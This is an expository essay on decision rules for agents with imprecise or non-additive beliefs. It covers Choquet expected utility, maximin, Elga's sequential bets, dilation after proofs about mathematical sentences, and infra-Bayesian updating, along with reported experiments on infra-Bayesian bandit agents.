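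A defender of single probabilities can reply that filler still has to pass tests. Kusum proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence, meaning that if it keeps making forecasts near 0.5, about half of those bits are 1s in the long run. An agent that bought a bet on 1 at 0.45 each time would therefore profit on average, even if the forecasts were filler. Perdomo and Recht similarly point out that, for the tests a defensive forecaster has guarded against, we can treat the outcomes as if they were tosses of coins with the announced probabilities.

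This protects an agent that takes every bet, but not one whose opponent chooses which bets to offer. If the opponent knows the odd bits in advance and offers the bet only before a 0, the agent loses 0.45 each time. A forecaster that sees the offers may eventually learn to distrust them, but only after the agent has lost money. An agent that judges each act by the worst distribution in a set would refuse the bet if it knew nothing about the chance of a 1 and accept it if it knew the chance was 0.5, but it could not tell from the forecast alone which situation it was in.

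The forecaster could publish an interval beside each number, perhaps the range allowed by every law consistent with the bits so far. But a long list of laws will usually include two that fit all those bits, one requiring the next bit to be 0 and the other requiring it to be 1, so no number satisfies both. For the interval to be useful, somebody has to decide how much success a law needs before it counts as learned, and the convergence theorems do not specify that.

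## How would an agent with non-additive beliefs choose?

An agent that assigns each sentence a single probability can rank its options by expected payoff. An agent with a credal set often can't, because the option with the highest expected payoff may differ between distributions in the set. It needs a further rule to choose. Most of the examples below use an agent whose probability for a mathematical sentence φ ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. It will pay up to 0.1 for a bet on φ and up to 0.2 for a bet on "not φ".

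### Choquet expected utility

In 1989 the economist David Schmeidler proposed axioms for an agent that ranks acts by the Choquet integral of their utility. According to an account on Serious Science, the integral comes from Gustave Choquet's work on electric charges in 1953–54, and the capacity can be read as a willingness to bet rather than as a frequency.

Ordinary expected utility theory relies on an independence axiom. If an agent prefers act f to act g, it must also prefer an equal mixture of f and any act h to an equal mixture of g and h. If it is indifferent between f and g, it must also be indifferent between the mixtures.

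The agent with prices of 0.1 and 0.2 breaks this rule. It is indifferent between a bet on "not φ" and a certain 0.2. When each of these is mixed equally with a bet on φ, the first mixture pays 0.5 whether φ is true or false. The second pays 0.6 if φ is true and 0.1 if it is false, so its Choquet integral is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The agent therefore strongly prefers the first mixture.

Schmeidler kept the axiom only for comonotonic acts. Two acts are comonotonic if no change from one case to another raises the payoff of one act and lowers the payoff of the other. Bets on φ and "not φ" are not comonotonic, so the agent may value one as a hedge for the other. Schmeidler also proved that such an agent's capacity is 2-monotone if and only if the agent never considers a mixture of two equally good acts worse than either act alone.

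People's bets on Ellsberg's urn show the same pattern. A third of the balls are red, and the rest are yellow and green in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, but prefer "yellow or green" to "red or green". The second choice adds green to each bet in the first, so no single probability distribution fits both preferences. A capacity fits them if it assigns 1/3 to red, 0 to yellow, 2/3 to "yellow or green" and 1/3 to "red or green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many experimental subjects choose this way, though some experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than researchers usually assume.

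De Finetti's betting argument also has a comonotonic version. In 2002 Enrico Diecidue and Peter Wakker let the gambler combine only comonotonic gambles, and proved that an agent avoids every such Dutch book exactly when its values are Choquet integrals. Suppose an agent values a bet on A at 0.4 and a bet on "A or B" at 0.9, where A and B are incompatible. These two bets are comonotonic, and together they pay 2 if A is true and 1 if B is. To avoid a Dutch book, the agent must value a gamble with those payoffs at 1.3. If it valued the gamble at 1.2, the gambler could buy it from the agent, sell the agent the two bets for 1.3, and gain 0.1 whatever happened.

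However, this theorem is a weak defence of non-additive beliefs, because it rules out the combinations of bets that would exploit them. If the agent bought and sold bets on φ at 0.1 and on "not φ" at 0.2, a gambler who was free to combine bets could buy both for 0.3 and collect 1. The agent needs some other reason to think that nobody will combine them, or it must charge more when it sells than it pays when it buys.

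### Maximin and unranked options

Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened independence further in 1989, requiring it only when h pays the same in every case. An agent that meets this weaker condition and likes hedges behaves as if it had a closed convex set of distributions and ranked each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. This rule, called maximin, agrees with Choquet expected utility for some credal sets but not for others, such as the one for Walley's football match.

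Other rules leave some options unranked. Walley's maximality rules out an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Isaac Levi's E-admissibility rules out an option unless it is best under at least one distribution. These two rules disagree when the agent must choose among a bet on φ, a bet on "not φ" and a certain payoff of 0.4.

| Option | Expected payoff | Maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
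|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on φ | 0.1 to 0.8 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
| Bet on "not φ" | 0.2 to 0.9 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
| 0.4 for certain | 0.4 | Chooses | Permits | Rejects |

Under every distribution, at least one of the two bets has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more, so the certain 0.4 is never the best option. But neither bet beats the certain 0.4 under every distribution. An agent using maximin chooses the certain 0.4 because it has the highest minimum expected payoff of the three options.

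An unranked pair of bets is different from a tie. If the prize for the bet on φ rose from 1 to 1.01, an indifferent agent would choose that bet, but maximality and E-admissibility would still permit either.

### Beliefs about a situation the agent only partly grasps

Schmeidler's axioms describe how an agent chooses but do not explain why its beliefs are non-additive. Mukerji (1996), in *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model*, offers an explanation that suits bounded agents. An agent that knows it has not foreseen every contingency will have non-additive beliefs. Mukerji shows that if the agent also acts with a certain kind of caution, Choquet expected utility can represent its preferences. He calls this a justification from "procedural rationality".

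*Coping with ignorance* (Ghirardato, 2001) similarly considers an agent that knows its view of the decision is too coarse, and applies the standard axioms of expected utility to the agent's preferences. In Ghirardato's working paper on the model, the agent's values are expectations with respect to a belief function.

Suppose, for example, that in 2003 a bettor gave probability 0.7 to the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, being 2 and 0.3 to its being more than 2, without considering what the larger values might be. A bet that ω is rational would win in the first case, but might win or lose in the second. If the bettor assumes the worst within each case, this bet is worth 0.7 and the opposite bet is worth 0. The bettor's beliefs about whether ω is rational are therefore non-additive, even though the beliefs about the two coarse cases are additive. Coarseness has this effect only because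 the bettor refuses to guess how to divide the 0.3 between rational and irrational values.

Limited awareness can also lead to a credal set. In *Ambiguity and awareness*, an agent has beliefs about i but is unaware that another factor, j, affects i. The agent cannot form a joint distribution over i and j, but it may still consider the distribution of i given each value of j, along with all mixtures of these distributions.

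### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that no acceptable rule tells an agent whose probability is an interval how to act. In his example, somebody tells the agent about two bets in advance, then offers them one after the other. The agent values money linearly and learns nothing between the offers. Here are the bets for the agent whose probability for φ ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

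| Bet | φ true | φ false | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with a single probability accepts A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. If an agent with non-additive beliefs considers each offer on its own, maximin requires it to refuse both, while maximality and E-admissibility only permit it to. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, since accepting both guarantees a gain of 5.

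The agent that refuses both bets misses a sure gain, but it does not suffer a sure loss, because it ends with what it started with. Its prices pass Walley's test for avoiding sure loss. As long as its beliefs stay fixed, a maximin agent that evaluates each trade together with everything it already holds also avoids a sure loss over a series of trades, because it never accepts a trade that lowers the worst expected value of its holdings.

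In mathematics, the agent may not know that a sure gain is on offer. Suppose φ and ψ are equivalent, but nobody has proved it yet. An agent with single probabilities of 0.7 for φ and 0.3 for ψ will refuse A on φ and B on ψ, so it also misses the 5. It will take the other side of both bets because it expects to gain 2.5 on each, and it will lose 5 for certain. An agent with an interval of 0.1 to 0.8 for each sentence refuses all four bets, so it misses the sure gain but avoids the sure loss.

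Elga's argument concerns perfect rationality. He grants in a footnote that rules such as maximin may describe how a non-ideal agent should use its imprecise beliefs, and that his argument does not count against the rules when they are read that way. But a bounded agent has little excuse in his original example, because it can add up the two bets without knowing anything about φ.

### Planning ahead

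An agent that knows both offers are coming can reason backwards. If it has accepted A, accepting B will raise its worst expected payoff from −5 to 5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B and end with 0. A maximin agent therefore accepts A and then B. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made this point, and Elga (2012) accepts it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrawing his objection to maximin. Backward reasoning doesn't help an agent that learns of B only after it has refused A.

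For rules that leave options unranked, Elga considers several ways to connect the two choices. One is that refusing A should narrow the agent's interval to 0.6–0.8, so that it has to accept B. Elga objects that someone who put on a raincoat would then have to become confident of rain. Refusing a bet on φ is equally poor evidence for φ.

Elga objects to the proposal that the agent should instead plan to accept B if it refuses A, and keep to the plan. Suppose Sally cares only about money. B pays her the same whether or not she was offered A earlier, so he sees no reason why she must accept B in one case but not the other. He makes the same objection to the idea that refusing both is irrational though neither refusal is irrational alone.

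The agent could also act on the midpoint of its interval, 0.45, and accept both bets. But Elga finds it strange that evidence too poor to support an exact probability for φ should support an exact betting price.

Levi accepts that an agent may refuse both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend rules that permit this. The Encyclopedia adds that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion.

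The unranked rules do give Elga's verdict if the agent chooses among whole plans. "Accept both" is worth 5 more than "refuse both" under every distribution, so the rules exclude refusing both. But it is hard to explain why the agent should keep to a plan when the rules, applied to its later choices alone, permit something else. This becomes harder still when the agent learns something between choices.

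### When a proof widens an interval

Let D be the sentence "the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 1". The agent gives D a probability of exactly 0.5. Let X be the sentence "this program will print 1", about a long-running program that prints either 0 or 1 and whose code the agent does not understand. The agent gives X a probability that ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and treats D and X as independent.

Somebody then proves either that D and X are equivalent or that D is equivalent to "not X". For a distribution that gives X probability x, D and X are both true with probability x/2 and both false with probability (1 − x)/2. The chance that they are equivalent is therefore 1/2, and the probability of D given that they are is

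(x/2)/(1/2) = x.

The agent knew D's probability exactly before seeing a proof. After a proof of equivalence, its probability for D ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and after the opposite proof, from 0.2 to 0.9. This widening of the agent's probability, whichever proof it sees, is called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White considers this a defect. He argues that if the agent knows its belief in D will become imprecise whatever it learns, that belief should be imprecise already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that intervals leave out part of the agent's beliefs. In the standard coin example, the agent ends up with the same interval whatever it learns, but with a different set of distributions in each case.

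Some of the strangeness comes from treating D and X as independent. An agent that learned the program prints a remote digit of pi would sensibly move its probability for X to 0.5, instead of giving D the old interval for X. But an agent with single probabilities can make the same mistake. If it began with a probability of 0.3 for X and treated X as independent of D, the proof would lower its probability for D from 0.5 to 0.3.

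Dilation can make a maximin agent avoid proofs. Suppose somebody offers it a bet on D for 0.45. Before the proof, the agent expects to gain 0.05 by buying. After either proof, its worst expected result from buying is a loss of at least 0.25, so it will refuse. If it can't buy until after the proof is due, it would pay up to 0.05 beforehand to prevent the proof from appearing. Elga mentions in his errata that maximin sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information. I. J. Good's theorem, on which Pettigrew bases his account of blameworthy ignorance, rules this out for agents with single probabilities under the usual assumptions.

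The agent can also suffer a sure loss, even though its beliefs avoid sure loss both before and after the proof. Suppose it buys the bet for 0.45, and after the proof somebody offers to buy it back for 0.25. The bet's worst expected value is now 0.1 or 0.2, depending on which proof appeared, so a maximin agent sells and loses 0.2 either way. An agent that follows Walley's prices keeps the bet, because the lowest price at which it would sell is now 0.8 or 0.9.

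Very wide intervals have the opposite problem, because evidence may never narrow them. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. If an agent's probability for "all green" ranges from 0 to 1, it will still range from 0 to 1 after the agent draws four billion green marbles. The same would be true of an agent that checked random inputs to find out whether a program prints 1 on every input or only on a tenth of them. But if its interval for "every input" started at 0.1 to 0.8, seeing the program print 1 once would move the interval to about 0.53 to 0.98, and seeing it three times would raise the lower end above 0.99.

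All these examples update a credal set by conditioning each distribution separately. Other methods exist, and Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that there is no single way to update. Some of the alternatives have their own problems, including sure loss.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. Each hypothesis can be an incomplete model, represented by a convex set of probability distributions. The agent takes the worst expected payoff within each hypothesis and averages these values, weighted by its prior probabilities for the hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy".

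In an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy explained why ordinary updating causes trouble for such an agent. Its best plan may hedge, so that it does tolerably well whatever happens. Once the agent updates on an observation, it forgets the branches that did not occur, so it no longer has a reason to follow the part of the plan that balanced them.

Writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy give an example. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then has to say "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in:

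- Copy pays 1 if the answer matches the coin, and 0 otherwise.
- Reverse Heads pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent answers. After heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

After tails, the agent should say "tails", because this raises the payoff in Copy and does not lower it in Reverse Heads. The table shows the expected payoff of each plan for what to say after heads. The first number in each sum comes from the coin landing heads, and the second from it landing tails.

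| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

If we leave out randomised answers, as Kosoy and Appel do, the better plan is to say "tails" every time. (An agent that said "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin landed heads would guarantee 0.625.) But if the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment in the ordinary way, each answer yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

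The solution is to keep the second number in each sum. An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure, like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a constant. The value of a payoff f is

min over (m, b) of { m(f) + b },

where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. When the agent observes an event L, it keeps only the part of m inside L, and adds to b whatever m says its plan would have earned outside L. After the coin lands heads, Copy has a weight of 0.5 on heads and a constant of 0.5, while Reverse Heads has a weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25. These give "heads" a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0.5, as in the original plan. A final rescaling makes a payoff of 0 worth 0 and a payoff of 1 worth 1, without changing the order.

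The same method lets the agent see the proof about D without abandoning its plan. Suppose it plans to buy the bet on D for 0.45 after either proof. Each proof has probability 1/2, so its expected gain for a given x is

½(x − 0.45) + ½(1 − x − 0.45) = 0.05.

When the proof of equivalence arrives, the agent keeps the second term as a constant. Buying is still worth 0.05 for every x, while refusing leaves only the constant, which is −0.125 when x is 0.8. The agent therefore buys as planned and has no reason to pay to avoid the proof. If it already holds a bet, it also won't sell that bet for 0.25.

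But the agent's beliefs after an observation then depend on what it stood to gain if it had observed something else. An agent with different bets at stake would update differently on the same proof. Elga's objection to planning also applies here, since the bets Sally could have made after the other proof can no longer affect her. Anyone who accepts infra-Bayesian updating has to think that an agent should choose as its earlier self would have wanted, even after the possibilities it was hedging against have been ruled out.

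### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first working agent of this kind. They tested it mainly on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a reward. When they gave it a single measure instead of a set, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four such problems.

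In another experiment, the chance of a reward could change every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 rewards per round. It would do so even if the first arm gave more rewards for a long time, because an opponent might be luring it to that arm. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

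In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities about the arms but none about whether the world was risky, and judged each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world. The table shows each agent's regret, or how far its expected reward fell short of the best possible for someone who knew the true world.

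| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian in risky worlds and did far better than a badly misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such choices.

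The misinformed Bayesian was an extreme case. The figures imply that each pull of a trapped arm adds 9.6 to an agent's regret. A Bayesian that knew which arm gave rewards more often would therefore avoid that arm if it thought the probability of a risky world was above about 4 per cent. An even prior would probably have prevented most of the disasters without any imprecision, but Aryal and colleagues did not report testing one.

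Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing $1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. None of the experiments involved uncertainty about mathematics.

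### Treating computations as part of the world

Kosoy proposes Turing reinforcement learning to handle logical uncertainty. The agent can act in the outside world and run programs on a computer, and its hypotheses cover both the world and what the programs will output. It can therefore learn a mathematical fact from a program's output, just as it learns about the world from observation. The agent may be unable to assign probabilities to some features of the world or to some outputs, and a hypothesis can relate those features to those outputs. Running a program is one of the agent's actions, so the agent weighs the drawbacks of thinking as it weighs those of any other action, as Savage wanted.

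Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, agreed in an online discussion with Kosoy that this might deal with logical uncertainty, but objected that the agent still has to follow the infra-Bayesian update rule. People sometimes sleep on a question and wake with a firmer opinion, without having learned anything they could state. Demski thinks such changes can be rational, and logical induction allows them because it restricts only which patterns of prices a trader can exploit. Kosoy answered that the person has in effect updated on hidden evidence, the results of computations. Demski replied that even if the theory can describe any such reasoner as observing a computation, describing the reasoning this way may take far more computing power than doing it. Kosoy conceded that hypotheses made only of opaque programs would be slow to learn, and suggested combining such programs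 with parts whose structure the agent can see.

They also disagreed about exploitability. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about traders who could never make their trades in its actual environment, and preferred to derive standards for belief from success in action. Demski accepted this as a weakness of betting arguments, but thought they had led to many properties that are attractive for other reasons. He suspected a broader theory could unite the two approaches, perhaps through a market with separate buying and selling prices. Exploitability alone could not determine the gap between those prices, since no trader can exploit an agent that buys only at 0 and sells only at 1. A combined theory would need the agent's goals, or something else, to keep the gap from growing.

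### Mathematics is not an opponent

Maximin makes sense against an opponent who will choose whatever is worst for the agent, but the digits of pi don't depend on anyone's bets. Suppose somebody sells 1,000 bets for 0.05 each, and each pays 1 if a particular remote digit of pi is 7. An agent with a probability of 0.1 for each buys them all and expects to gain 50. A maximin agent whose interval for each digit runs from 0 to 1 buys none of them, though nothing about the digits justifies this caution.

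The person offering the bets may be an opponent, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people make Ellsberg's choices because they are used to bets whose odds someone can manipulate. An agent with single probabilities can take this into account. Suppose half of all sellers know the digit and offer a bet on 7 only when it would lose, while the rest know nothing and always offer it. When the agent receives an offer, its probability that the digit is 7 falls to

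(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053.

If half of all buyers are equally well informed, an offer to buy the bet raises the probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18. The agent should therefore buy at no more than 0.053 and sell at no less than 0.18, even though its beliefs are always additive.

Kosoy and Appel use the worst case because it gives a guarantee, not because they assume that the world is hostile. An agent without an opponent will do better than its guarantee. How much the agent gives up for that guarantee depends on the width of the set. In the trap experiment, the agent would not settle on any probability for a danger that was usually absent, and it did worse as a result in almost every round.

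The researcher Nate Soares rejects the idea of a special kind of uncertainty that probabilities can't represent. He argues that the usual examples only describe the limits of a bounded Bayesian, who may not think of the right hypothesis or may be unable to find a precise degree of belief by introspection. Such a reasoner can set aside some probability for possibilities it hasn't thought of, and can expect its opinions to change. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 0.5 but expects a week of computing to move this to either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. A bet that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if φ is true is worth 0.05 to it now. If it can wait a week, it will buy the bet only if its probability has risen to 0.9, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The agent can recognise that its opinion is poorly supported, and put a value on improving it, without using an interval of probabilities.

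Soares adds that an agent must settle on a number when it eventually has to act, even if the precision feels absurd. But the need to act does not by itself require a number, because maximin also selects an action. Soares recognises that someone who refuses to maximise expected utility can avoid his conclusion, so the disagreement is partly about how to choose and not only about what to believe. This disagreement matters little in practice for a remote digit of pi, where symmetry determines the probability. But for a conjecture such as "P is not equal to NP", an agent may find no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.9. If offered a bet at 0.8, Soares's agent has to work out whether its probability is above or below 0.8, while an agent with the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 may decline to buy or sell.
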